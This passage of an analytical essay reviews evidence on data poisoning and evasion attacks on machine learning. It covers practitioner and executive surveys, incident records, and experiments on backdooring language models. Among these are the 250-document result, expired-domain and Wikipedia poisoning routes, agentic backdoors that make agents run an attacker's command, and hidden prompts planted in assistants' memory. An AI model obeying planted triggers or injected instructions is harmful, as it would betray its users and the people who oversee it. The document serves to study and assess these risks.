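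Outsiders can also poison a model without access to the company's data, by tampering with the model or its original training data before the company gets it. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) took models that others had trained and trained them further on their own data.

Evasion looks far more feasible than poisoning in the same survey. Outsiders could send inputs to 39.5% of the systems, and 34.6% met the conditions for evasion without knowledge of the model's parameters. That is about five times the share with training data open to outsiders, though the gap would narrow if public data counted as access. Practitioners in the earlier survey, however, rated poisoning as more relevant than evasion, so access alone does not explain their ratings.

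The survey also helps explain why real attackers would rarely compute gradients. Outsiders had access to both the model and its inputs in only 4.1% of cases. In the other cases, they would have to estimate the gradient from the model's answers or train a copy, and 36.5% of respondents allowed no queries.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that practitioners may show little concern about attacks because few systems are open to outsiders. This explanation is reasonable, but the survey cannot confirm it because respondents can't report access routes they haven't noticed in their own systems. The sample also leaned towards Europe and North America, and the researchers did not send the questionnaire to people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT, so the survey shows little about companies that use language models without building any.

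### Thirty-two incidents

*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, March 2024) covers what attackers have done, rather than what their access would let them do. It combines earlier reports with newly collected ones in a database of 32 security incidents involving AI.

Thirty-two incidents is a small total for all kinds of attacks on all kinds of AI systems, and only some of them targeted the AI itself. Grosse and colleagues attribute many of the incidents to companies not following ordinary good practice in security and privacy. Most of the incidents that the 139 practitioners described fit this pattern. Grosse and colleagues suggest that access control may help against attacks on the AI itself. This also applies to poisoning, but controlling access to a database does not stop someone from putting false text on a public website.

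The published reports often lack basic information about the company and how it used AI, which makes it hard to work out what the attackers wanted. A report that a model gave bad answers could describe data poisoning, a hostile input or an ordinary fault, and a reader cannot tell which without knowing how the company collected its data and when it last retrained the model.

The 32 incidents cannot give a rate either, because nobody knows how many systems were at risk or over what period. The number of poisoning cases in the database therefore would not show how likely a company is to suffer one. A collection like this can show that a kind of attack has happened and how it worked, but not that other kinds never happen.

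In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues quoted a 2020 forecast by the consulting firm Gartner that 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022. Published records may miss nearly all attacks, but neither the incident database nor the phishing logs contained evidence of a share like that.

### The attacks that nobody counts

The most common objection to evidence from incident records is that defenders see only the attacks they detect. For an attack to enter the records, someone has to notice that something is wrong, recognize an attacker behind it and make the case public. The expected number of recorded cases is therefore

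recorded cases = attacks × P(noticed) × P(recognized as an attack) × P(made public)

Suppose there are 100 poisoning attacks and 100 evasion attacks in a year (all numbers here are invented). Defenders notice 20% of the poisonings and recognize half of those as attacks. They notice 80% of the evasions and recognize three quarters of those. Companies disclose one in ten of the recognized attacks of each type. Public records would contain one poisoning and six evasions, although the attacks were equally common.

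Poisoning probably goes unnoticed more often than evasion. A phishing page that gets past a detector eventually reaches a victim, who may complain, and the page remains as evidence. A poisoned model may give wrong answers months after the attacker changed the training data, and a few bad records among millions look like ordinary mistakes.

Practitioners do not seem to know how likely they are to notice an attack on their AI. In the survey of 271 people, Grosse and colleagues asked respondents to rate this likelihood from 1 to 100. The answers formed a bell curve around 50, with half of them between about 25 and 75. The researchers judged the answers too uninformative to use and left them out of their analysis.

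The objection is limited, though, because it is consistent with any number of hidden attacks, including none. Records still provide some evidence, since frequent attacks should produce at least a few known cases, but the absence of records can rule out widespread poisoning only when combined with an estimate of how often attacks become public. If each poisoning attack has a 1% chance of becoming public, a year without a recorded case is compatible with up to about 300 attacks, because with 300 the chance of seeing none is about 5%. If the chance is 0.1%, the limit rises to about 3,000.

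The argument is also stronger for some kinds of poisoning than for others. Mass false labelling leaves thousands of suspicious reports and makes the filter noticeably worse for users, so service operators probably detect much of it, whether or not they publish what they find. A backdoor is harder to notice, but planting one takes more skill and planning, which the evidence on phishing suggests most attackers avoid when they can. The poisoning that attackers are most likely to attempt is therefore also the easiest to spot.

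The same problem affects the evidence that attackers do not compute gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues write that they could be certain only by asking the attackers. They call for better forensic methods, which would let an investigator work out how someone made a malicious input, and point to a 2022 paper on tracing poisoning back to its source. They acknowledge in their conclusion that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

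Others have worked on how companies report incidents. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) proposed categories for AI security incidents, based on discussions with people from companies, research, non-profit organizations and government, because no practical standard existed. The problem was still open in July 2026, when the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) stated that existing procedures cover data leaks reasonably well but offer no clear way to detect attacks on a model's integrity, which include poisoning, or to find out who was responsible. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (September 2026) addressed reports about compromised AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks. It was written by a large group that included people from Microsoft's Security Response Center and several universities.

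### Whether research should wait for attackers

Researchers who study sophisticated attacks can reply that their job is to find weaknesses before criminals do. In the online discussion with the head of AI at Sophos, the researcher Battista Biggio argued that showing such weaknesses makes attacks harder and teaches people that models don't always learn what their makers expect. Apruzzese and colleagues accept much of this, including that researchers may appropriately assume an attacker with perfect knowledge. They object only when companies have to pay for defences against unlikely attacks.

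Waiting for the first attack does more harm with poisoning than with evasion. A company can block a new phishing page the day it discovers the trick, but if it discovers poisoned training data, it has to find and remove the bad records and retrain the model, and it may have relied on wrong answers in the meantime. Lawmakers have also chosen not to wait, since Article 15 of the EU AI Act names poisoning among the attacks that providers must address "where appropriate". Grosse and colleagues stress those two words because the survey of 271 practitioners showed that access varies so much between systems.

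However, looking ahead helps only if researchers choose realistic conditions. Most companies learn little about their own risk from an attack that requires control over 20% of their training data, even if the attack works perfectly in the laboratory.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the claim about gradients by considering an attacker who does not use them. This attacker tries random changes to a file, keeps the one that works best and repeats, whereas a gradient would have pointed to the most promising changes. An attacker who cannot compute gradients may therefore still find the same weaknesses by trial and error, but only if they can see the detector's answers.

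*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers systems that detect intrusions into computer networks, draws the opposite lesson. It repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system, and argues that expensive defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit in this field. It also makes the good point that outsiders normally cannot query an intrusion detector or see its parameters. But Apruzzese and colleagues did not examine any intrusion detectors in their case studies, so the lack of evidence in this field is partly due to a lack of searching. Neither paper's argument about gradients applies to an attacker who corrupts training data with false labels.

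## 2023–2026: Poisoning in experiments and in recorded incidents

Practitioners already rated poisoning highly in 2020 and 2022, when researchers had said little about how an outsider could get bad records into the large web datasets used to train many newer models. Between 2023 and 2026, several teams studied that question and found that poisoning could take less money and less text than earlier papers had assumed. They ran their experiments on their own models and their own copies of the data. The public record of real attacks on training data hardly grew during those years.

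### Getting into the dataset

Hundreds of papers on poisoning assume that the attacker can already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could do so.

Large image datasets can be poisoned through expired domain names. Their makers often cannot distribute the pictures because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, so they publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each picture, and each user downloads the pictures again. When a website's owner lets its domain name lapse, anyone can buy the name and put a different picture at the old address, while the published list stays the same.

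An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 408 million images, for about $60 a year. For $1,000, the share ranged from at least 0.01% to at least 0.6% across the datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined, and older datasets were generally more exposed. These shares are far smaller than the 10–30% that Grosse and colleagues found in most poisoning papers. But when Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it, the model misclassified the target picture 60% of the time.

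The researchers also bought some of the lapsed domains to see whether anyone still downloaded the pictures. They answered requests with an error message instead of an image, and over six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

The second way is to edit Wikipedia shortly before it makes one of the twice-monthly copies that developers train on. Wikipedia copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before its turn. Editors remove a lot of vandalism from the site within minutes, but the copy would still contain the edit. From 18 months of past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get changes into the copies of 6.5% of English articles. For other languages the median was 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and they doubt that anyone could reach these figures in practice, because Wikipedia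 limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive addresses.

Control over 6.5% of Wikipedia would give control over different shares of a model's training data, depending on the text collection used. In Dolma, it would be about 0.27% of the tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. In a later version, Dolma 3, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents, so 6.5% of it is about 0.004% of them.

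Publishing the attack also made it harder to carry out. After the researchers warned the maintainers, six of the datasets began to include a cryptographic hash for each image, which no longer matches if the image changes. However, this check can also reject harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and 1.8 million of those had changed. Requiring an exact match would discard about 62% of the surviving images, most of which had probably just been resized or saved in another format.

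### The 250 documents

The best-known experiment of the period, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), tested how many poisoned documents an attack needs. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Earlier experiments had given the attacker a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so this makes the attack look less realistic as models grow. For the largest model in the new study, 0.1% would have been about 155,000 documents.

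Souly and colleagues instead kept the number of poisoned documents fixed. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The documents taught the models a backdoor, which made them write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. They trained 72 models, with three runs of each configuration.

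The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the text for the largest, which had 13 billion parameters. If success had depended on the percentage, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents. A possible explanation is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean text.

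Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. This experiment is closer to the work of the many survey respondents who fine-tune other people's models. Souly and colleagues point out that fine-tuning data often comes from contractors, though researchers have studied less closely whether an attacker could gain access that way.

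The researchers state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. They put the documents into the training data themselves rather than testing whether an attacker could. Their backdoor made models write gibberish after a secret phrase, which is only a nuisance, and they did not test whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. They also did not put the poisoned models through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, more training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor.

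Press accounts dropped most of these limits. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, and the study did not involve posting documents online, but ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reported that attackers need only post 250 documents online to put a backdoor into a language model of any size. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* told business readers that fewer than 300 poisoned files are enough to mislead a language model. A manager who reads such an article before answering a survey may be much more alarmed about poisoning than the experiment justifies.

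### From a web page to a finished model

Researchers have since tested some of the missing steps. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text posted in the comment sections of ordinary websites would end up in a training set. They multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the quality filters)

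Samples of real web pages gave an estimate of 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. This is the chance that a page picked at random has comments and reaches the training data with them intact, and it is low mostly because few pages have comments. For pages that have them, the chance is about 4%, so if someone posted 250 comments, about ten would reach the training data.

The researchers only simulated this, inserting the comments into saved copies of web pages because testing on live sites could have harmed the people who run them. Websites may block automated comments in ways that a saved page doesn't show, and other developers may filter their data differently. The estimate is also hard to compare with the figure of 250 documents, since the comments averaged 37.5 words and the gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it.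 In experiments by Graf and colleagues, this removed gibberish attacks, but about two thirds of the false claims remained.

They then trained small models on data containing comments that favoured one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. Before any further training, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the planted brand in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% without poison. After ordinary instruction training, the figures were 54.0% with poison and 51.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept more of the bias.

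Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with model size. They poisoned the raw training text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to plant a backdoor meant to make them run an attacker's command. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest.

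The 92.7% figure came from a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, and a trigger that could turn up in a user's own request. With a rarer trigger, which the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, the largest agent's figure fell to 10.5%. The researchers tested smaller numbers of poisoned documents only with the rarer trigger. At 2,500 documents, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run, while 50,000 documents gave 0.8%, so chance accounts for much of the variation at this level. The 250-document result therefore does not hold for an agent that has gone through its whole training, at least for this trigger.

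The two studies may be compatible. A slight preference for a car brand competes with what a model otherwise learns about giving balanced answers, while a backdoor stays dormant during clean training because the data doesn't contain its trigger. The studies also used models of different sizes. Nobody has run such an experiment at the scale of a leading commercial model, and Hu and colleagues call the effect of scale the most consequential open question.

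Making a model worse in general is a different task from planting a backdoor. In ScienceAlert's *'Poisoned' AI Could Be The Future of Digital Security Risks*, the author describes a study from January 2025 in which researchers replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation, and the models became more likely to make harmful medical errors. That attack was still aimed at one subject. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured overall quality instead, by how much worse a model predicted clean text after training on corrupted data. The loss followed an approximate power law:

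loss of quality ≈ C · (share of poisoned data)^a

C and a are constants fitted to the results, and both changed with the size of the model and the length of its training. Halving the poisoned share would halve the damage if a were 1 and cut it to a quarter if a were 2. In either case, an attacker who wants to damage the whole model has to add poisoned data in proportion to the dataset's growth. Halder and colleagues did not test backdoors, so their result does not rule out that a fixed number of documents could be enough to plant one.

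Together, the experiments give organizations more reason to worry about hidden, narrow changes in models that someone else trained on web text, but almost no new reason to worry about a sales forecast that a company trains on its own records.

### Poisoning on record

All of these were demonstrations. The next table lists the cases in which people outside a laboratory altered material that a model might learn from or that it reads while working. For each case, it shows separately whether someone acted deliberately, whether the material reached the training data, and whether a model behaved differently as a result, because reports often conflate these facts.

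| Case | Who established it | Deliberate? | In the training data? | Did it change a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False "not spam" reports to Gmail, 2017–18 | Google | Yes | Probably | Google has not published this |
| Altered ransomware on VirusTotal, 2020 | Researchers at McAfee | Yes, but the motive is unclear | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nightshade images, since 2024 | The artists, who do it openly | Yes | Likely, but nobody has shown it | Only in laboratory tests |
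| Pravda network of websites, reported in 2025 | Outside researchers | They infer it from the pattern | Unknown | Chatbots cite the sites, perhaps through web search |
| Hidden prompts for AI assistants, 2026 | Microsoft | Yes | No | No, though some assistants may have stored the instructions |

The Gmail case has the strongest evidence. Bursztein, who worked on abuse prevention at Google, wrote in 2018 that spammers had reported huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate to mislead the filter. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Google could see who sent the reports and how many there were, so it is unlikely to have mistaken ordinary errors for an attack. However, this is Google's account of its own product, and outsiders cannot tell how much spam got through because of the attacks.

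VirusTotal is a website where people upload suspicious files to have them scanned by dozens of antivirus programs. Security companies also use the files to improve their products. In 2020, researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual number of samples from one family of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files. MITRE's catalogue of attacks lists the case as poisoning. According to MITRE, someone had used a tool to produce many variants of one file, and antivirus programs assigned the variants to the same family, even those that would not run. A detector trained on them would have learned from bad data. But the uploader may have been testing the tool or checking which variants escaped detection, and no company has reported a damaged model.

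Nightshade is a program from the University of Chicago that makes changes to a picture that people can barely see, but an image generator trained on many such pictures learns the wrong thing. Artists use it on work they post online to discourage companies from taking it without permission. It fits the definition of data poisoning, though whether it is an attack depends on one's view of the copying. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* describes a wider movement that wants to fill the web with bad material until chatbots become useless, and notes that AI companies filter and review their data before training. The power law found by Halder and colleagues suggests this would be hard, because general damage depends on the share of bad data, and the movement would have to produce a noticeable part of the web.

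The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. ExecutiveGov cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that describes the network as a coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. It also cites later research by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, which found that popular chatbots cite the network's domains. These citations are weak evidence of poisoned training data, because many chatbots search the web before they answer and can cite a Pravda page they find this way even if their training data contained nothing from the network. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by asking the same questions with web search switched off.

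Microsoft's case from 2026 is clearer, but it is context poisoning rather than data poisoning in the strict sense. Some companies put hidden instructions into the "summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, telling the visitor's AI assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. The assistant may store such a prompt in its memory, but nobody retrains the model on it. According to ITPro, Microsoft examined links in e-mail traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies. Microsoft calls this "AI recommendation poisoning", and ITPro discusses it in an article about data poisoning, so a respondent who has heard of it could easily report it in a survey that asks about poisoned data.

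A few other cases are weaker or more ambiguous. Tay probably counts partly as a poisoning incident, and the incidents that practitioners and executives report in surveys are supported only by their own accounts. None of the papers or articles discussed here reports a confirmed case of an outsider changing a commercial language model by poisoning its training data.

### Why the record gives no rate

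Counting strictly, the table contains one target with confirmed, hostile poisoning of training data: Gmail, with at least four attempts. A looser count would include VirusTotal and Nightshade. Either way the number is a minimum, and like the 32 incidents that Grosse and colleagues collected, it gives no rate. To calculate one, a researcher would need

rate = recorded attacks / (systems watched × years × chance that an attack gets noticed and reported)

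Suppose a database covers 10,000 systems and records five attacks on them over two years (invented figures). If people noticed and reported every attack, the rate would be 0.025% per system per year. If they noticed and reported only one in a hundred, the same five records would imply a rate of 2.5%, which a security manager would treat as a serious risk.

The number of systems is also uncertain, because nobody has agreed what to count. The four Gmail attempts were all against one system at one company. A poisoned web dataset could affect every model trained on it, and the companies using those models might count themselves as victims too. Dividing by models, companies or datasets gives different rates, and no public register lists any of the three.

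Carlini and colleagues came closest to a proper search for poisoning, because they knew which dataset they were examining and what an attack on it would look like. In the 2018 dataset, they checked domains hosting more than ten images for pictures that had changed after the domain got a new owner. They found one such domain, which belonged to a domain trader and served advertisements. In LAION-400M, 4.2 million domains hosted at least one changed image. They checked a few thousand of these domains and found nothing malicious.

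When a random sample of n items contains no cases, the true share could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. If 2,000 of the domains had been a random sample, up to 0.15% of the 4.2 million, or about 6,300 domains, could have been malicious. The search also covered only one kind of attack on two datasets, and the LAION check ended in August 2022, before the paper made the method public.

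Detection is harder still for someone who has only the finished model. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, against 58.3% for a clean one. A company could test its own checks by adding harmless marked records to its training data and counting how many its staff found. This would estimate the last term of the formula, though only for poison that resembles the marked records.

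Incident databases would be more useful if each entry gave the date when someone altered the data as well as the date of discovery, since text planted in 2023 may not affect a model until 2025 or later. A useful entry would also list the model versions trained on the data, how investigators ruled out an accident, whether the model's answers changed, and whether the event was an attack or a researcher's test. Databases built from news stories and voluntary reports rarely have this information. They also have no entries for companies that searched their data and found nothing, and those searches would be needed to calculate the formula's denominator.

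The recorded cases also come from an unusual group of organizations. Google, McAfee and Microsoft employ people to look for abuse and publish what they find, and their services take in material from millions of strangers. A hospital that trains a model on its patients' records is less exposed to strangers, but nobody outside would notice if an employee altered the data. TechRadar suggests that hospitals and banks are more attractive targets because their models often use narrower datasets with fewer security checks. Public records are not enough to confirm or refute this, because a hospital that discovered such an attack would have little reason to announce it.

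## 2025–2026: Surveys of executives and security leaders

Surveys can reveal poisoning attacks that public records miss, because a hospital that would never announce an attack might still admit to one on a confidential questionnaire. Several companies published large surveys in 2025 and 2026. They mostly questioned executives and heads of security, who may never have built a model, and each company sells something that a worried respondent might buy.

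The largest survey is *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026), for which the consulting firm PwC polled 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries. Cognizant (2026), which sells IT services, polled 201 senior security leaders at US organizations. HiddenLayer (2026), which sells software that protects AI systems, surveyed 250 IT and security leaders. IO (formerly ISMS.online), which sells software that helps companies comply with security standards, surveyed about 3,000 security managers in the UK and the US in 2025.

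| Publisher | What respondents reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PwC | Attacks they are least prepared for | 52% include data poisoning |
| Cognizant | Top concerns, and attacks experienced | 26% name context poisoning as a top concern, 92% report experiencing it |
| HiddenLayer | AI breaches in the past 12 months | 31% do not know whether they had one |
| IO | Attacks experienced in the past year | About a quarter report data poisoning |

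These figures measure different things (preparedness, concern, experience and ignorance), so averaging them or ranking them against each other would not make sense. PwC's summary and HiddenLayer's press release describe the respondents but not how the companies recruited them. Publishers of business surveys often buy answers from online panels, which are convenience samples, however large, because their members sign up to fill in questionnaires for a reward.

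### PwC: the attacks leaders feel least prepared for

In PwC's survey, which ran between May and July 2026, 52% of security and risk leaders listed data poisoning among the AI-enabled attacks they were least prepared to address. Adversarial attacks also received 52%, and autonomous botnets, networks of hijacked computers that AI directs, came first with 53%. In its Irish edition of the results, PwC (2026) adds a fourth entry at 47%, "adaptive malware and polymorphic evasion", which means malicious software that keeps changing so that scanners do not recognize it. Of all respondents, 36% worked for companies with at least $5 billion in annual revenue, and 58% were in Western Europe or North America.

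According to Help Net Security's *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders’ AI threat list*, 52% of these leaders put poisoning among their top five gaps, so some of them may have put it fifth rather than first.

The strength of the result also depends on how many attacks were on the list. If every leader named five, the percentages for all entries add up to 500. The four published entries total 204, which leaves 296 for the others. None of those can have scored more than 47%, so there must have been at least seven of them, making at least eleven entries in total. On a list of eleven, the average entry scores about 45%, and poisoning is only six or seven points above it. On a list of 15, the average is 33%, and poisoning stands out much more. The list could have been shorter than eleven if many leaders named fewer than five attacks.

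The order of the top three means little. PwC's previous edition included 1,740 security leaders. If a similar number answered this question and they were a random sample, each percentage would have a margin of error of more than two points, so 53% and 52% would effectively be tied.

National results are even weaker evidence. According to CIOL's *PwC*, a news article on the Indian edition, data poisoning ranked first in India with 58%, ahead of botnets with 57% and adversarial attacks with 55%. PwC surveyed 99 leaders in India, and some of them may not have answered this question, so the gap between data poisoning and botnets amounts to a single person.

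### From "least prepared" to "most concerned"

PwC asked about preparedness, and the answers are believable. In the previous edition, *New world, new rules*, only 41% of organizations had put data quality capabilities in place company-wide, and 40% had done the same for finding and cataloguing data. A company that doesn't know what data it holds would struggle to find altered records, whether or not it expects anyone to alter them.

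Reports of PwC's results often presented a lack of preparedness as concern. PwC's own Irish edition calls autonomous botnets "the leading global concern" and gives the same 53%. CIOL writes that Indian leaders feel least prepared for data poisoning, "with 58% citing it as a concern". Muncaster (2026), in *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds*, reports that 52% of leaders called adversarial AI attacks the biggest preparedness gap. PwC's figure for attacks on AI systems was 50%, from a separate question about all cyber threats. It counted leaders who named these attacks as one of their biggest gaps, not necessarily the biggest.

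The previous survey asked about concern. According to PwC's *Irish firms weigh up risks posed by AI* (2026), the AI attack scenarios that worried organizations most were AI-powered malware (62%), AI-powered supply chain attacks (56%) and deepfake social engineering (48%), in which criminals use faked voices or video to trick staff. Poisoning entered the top three a year later, when the question was about preparedness. Leaders may find poisoning hard to defend against without worrying about it much, but the list of attacks also changed between the two surveys, so comparing them can't show this.

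The general question about cyber threats changed too, as the figures for four of the threats show.

| Threat | Previous edition, top three | 2027 edition, top five |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems | Not on the list | 50% |
| Cloud-related threats | 33% | 40% |
| Third-party breach | 27% | 34% |
| Ransomware | 20% | 33% |

Security leaders named two more threats in the second survey, so the percentages would have risen even if no one had changed their mind. Attacks on AI systems ranked first in the 2027 survey but were not among the twelve threats on the earlier list. Respondents might have ranked them first a year earlier if PwC had offered the choice.

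The heading "AI-enabled attacks" could also have confused respondents. Botnets and adaptive malware use AI as a weapon, whereas data poisoning and adversarial attacks target AI systems. A respondent who had never heard of data poisoning could reasonably have thought it meant criminals using AI to corrupt company records, which any company might feel unprepared for. The term "adversarial attacks" is also ambiguous, because Help Net Security takes it to mean evasion, but researchers in adversarial machine learning study poisoning too. The site explains data poisoning clearly to its readers, but the leaders surveyed may have seen only the name.

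### Cognizant: 26% concerned, 92% affected

Cognizant concluded from its poll that security leaders worry least about the attacks that happen most. While 26% named context poisoning as a top concern, 92% reported experiencing it. For prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in text it reads, the figures were 38% and 93%. Cognizant also places data poisoning among the threats with the highest incident rates. More familiar threats, such as phishing, ranked higher as concerns and occurred less often.

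The percentages conflict with another figure in the same report. Cognizant says 83% of the organizations, or about 167 of the 201, had any AI-related security incident in the past 24 months. But 92% of 201 is about 185, so at least 18 leaders would have experienced context poisoning without having had an AI-related incident.

The figures would be consistent if leaders counted failed attempts as experiences but not as incidents. The 92% would then be a poor measure of harm. Similarly, nearly every company receives phishing e-mails, and most of those e-mails do no damage.

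The 92% may instead apply only to organizations that had an incident. In that case, about 153 of the 201, or 76%, had experienced context poisoning.

A third explanation would reverse Cognizant's conclusion. Elsewhere in the report, an "incident rate" is the share of a group of organizations that had any AI-related incident, such as 71% of those with complete visibility into the AI they use. If Cognizant calculated the rates for threats in the same way, the 92% would be the share of leaders worried about context poisoning whose organizations had had any AI-related incident, or about 48 of 52 people. The figure would then suggest that leaders become somewhat more likely to worry about attacks on AI after an AI incident. Cognizant's wording, that 92% "report having experienced it", is evidence against this explanation, but the explanation would account for a single threat having a higher rate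 than all AI incidents together.

Even if the 92% figure is right, leaders who rank context poisoning low are not necessarily neglecting it. It may be common but do little damage, like phishing at the hypothetical company in the first section.

Cognizant also interprets high and low incident rates differently depending on the group. Organizations whose security function is led by a chief information security officer had the highest rate, 93%, which Cognizant attributes to better detection and reporting. Organizations with complete visibility into their AI systems should detect the most incidents, but their rate was 12 points below average, which Cognizant attributes to better protection. Both explanations could be true. But about 54 of the roughly 76 organizations with complete visibility reported an incident, compared with about 113 of the other 125, or 90%. Organizations without complete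 visibility may be easier to attack, and some of them may have been guessing.

### What counts as poisoning now

When Microsoft interviewed organizations in 2020, poisoning meant tampering with a model's training data. Many companies now use language models that somebody else trained and connect them to their own documents. Suppose a company's assistant answers staff questions by searching a shared folder. Someone at a supplier adds a document with a false bank account number, and the assistant gives that number to the accounts department. Staff would probably say that someone had poisoned the assistant, although the model has not changed.

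Some agents keep notes from one task to the next, which gives attackers another way to attack. An attacker who gets a false instruction into those notes can influence the agent's work weeks later, as the companies behind the "summarize with AI" buttons tried to do.

| What the attacker does | Does the model itself change? | How to repair it | Does it fit the 2022 description, "altering training data"? |
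|---|---|---|---|
| Reports spam as legitimate so that a filter learns from the reports | Yes | Remove the reports and retrain | Yes |
| Plants false text in a document that an assistant looks up | No | Delete the document | No |
| Gets a hidden instruction into an agent's memory | No | Clear the memory | No |
| Publishes a model with a hidden trigger for others to download | It was altered before the company got it | Replace the model | Only if the attacker did it through the training data |
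| Hides malware in a model file | Not necessarily | Replace the file and clean the computers | No |

Respondents to HiddenLayer's survey cited malware in public model and code repositories as the most common source of AI-related breaches (35%), yet 93% still relied on such repositories. The malware runs on the computer of whoever opens the file, like any other malicious download. HiddenLayer does not call this poisoning, but a respondent who has found such a "poisoned model" might report it as poisoning on another company's survey.

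Cognizant deals with the problem better than PwC by listing data poisoning, context poisoning and prompt injection separately, but the line between the last two is still unclear. A hidden instruction in a document is both prompt injection, because the model obeys it, and context poisoning, because an attacker planted it in what the model reads. A leader who has suffered one such attack could truthfully report both.

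The broader meaning can raise the reported rate even if attacks are no more frequent. As an invented example, suppose that two of 100 companies had their training data altered, another 25 had false text planted in documents that their assistants read, and another five had an agent's memory altered. A survey that uses the 2022 description would find 2% if everyone answered correctly, while one that asks about "poisoning" without explaining the term could find 32%.

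The respondents also differ. Many of the executives in the recent surveys probably know AI mainly as a product their company buys, unlike the model builders who answered in 2020 and 2022. Ten of Microsoft's 28 organizations (36%) picked poisoning in 2020, and 52% of PwC's leaders felt unprepared for it in 2026. These figures don't show a rise, because the surveys differ in format, question, respondents and what "poisoning" means.

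### A quarter of companies poisoned?

IO's result is the most dramatic because respondents were reporting attacks they say have already happened. About a quarter of the 3,000 organizations, or roughly 750, reported one. If even 1% of those cases had become public, people would know of seven or eight victims from this sample alone, but researchers have found very few confirmed attacks on training data anywhere. In the 2022 questionnaire, only about 1% of practitioners described one.

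Wrong answers can produce a result like this when the event is rare. Suppose that someone poisoned the training data of 1% of companies, that 80% of those companies say so in a survey, and that 10% of the remaining companies wrongly say yes. All three figures are assumptions. For 1,000 companies they give the following:

| | Companies | Say they were poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Really poisoned | 10 | 8 |
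| Not poisoned | 990 | 99 |
| Total | 1,000 | 107 |

In the survey, 10.7% of companies report that they have suffered poisoning, although the true figure is 1%. Only eight of the 107 reports are true, or about 7%. The errors do not cancel out, because 990 companies can wrongly say yes and only ten can wrongly say no.

*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, describes the general problem. The title refers to surveys in which men report more female partners than women report male ones, although the totals have to match. The paper argues that exaggeration distorts estimates of the money lost to cybercrime even more, because one exaggerated loss can outweigh hundreds of honest answers. If one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, that answer alone adds $10 billion to the estimate for a population of 200 million.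 A single false answer has less effect on a survey that only counts victims, since each respondent adds at most one. But both kinds of survey depend on unverified answers from the few people who say they were victims.

The same calculation also works backwards from a published result, using the formula applied to Microsoft's picks in the section on practitioners' interviews. The next table takes IO's result as 25% and again assumes that 80% of real victims say they were victims.

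| Companies that wrongly say yes | True share of poisoned companies |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 24% | 2% |

IO's figure is therefore compatible with both widespread poisoning and almost none. The survey's size doesn't narrow that range. If the 3,000 managers were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 1.6 points, much smaller than the differences in the table. Only an estimate of the share of wrong answers could do that, and asking about a made-up threat, as the 2022 questionnaire did, would provide a rough one.

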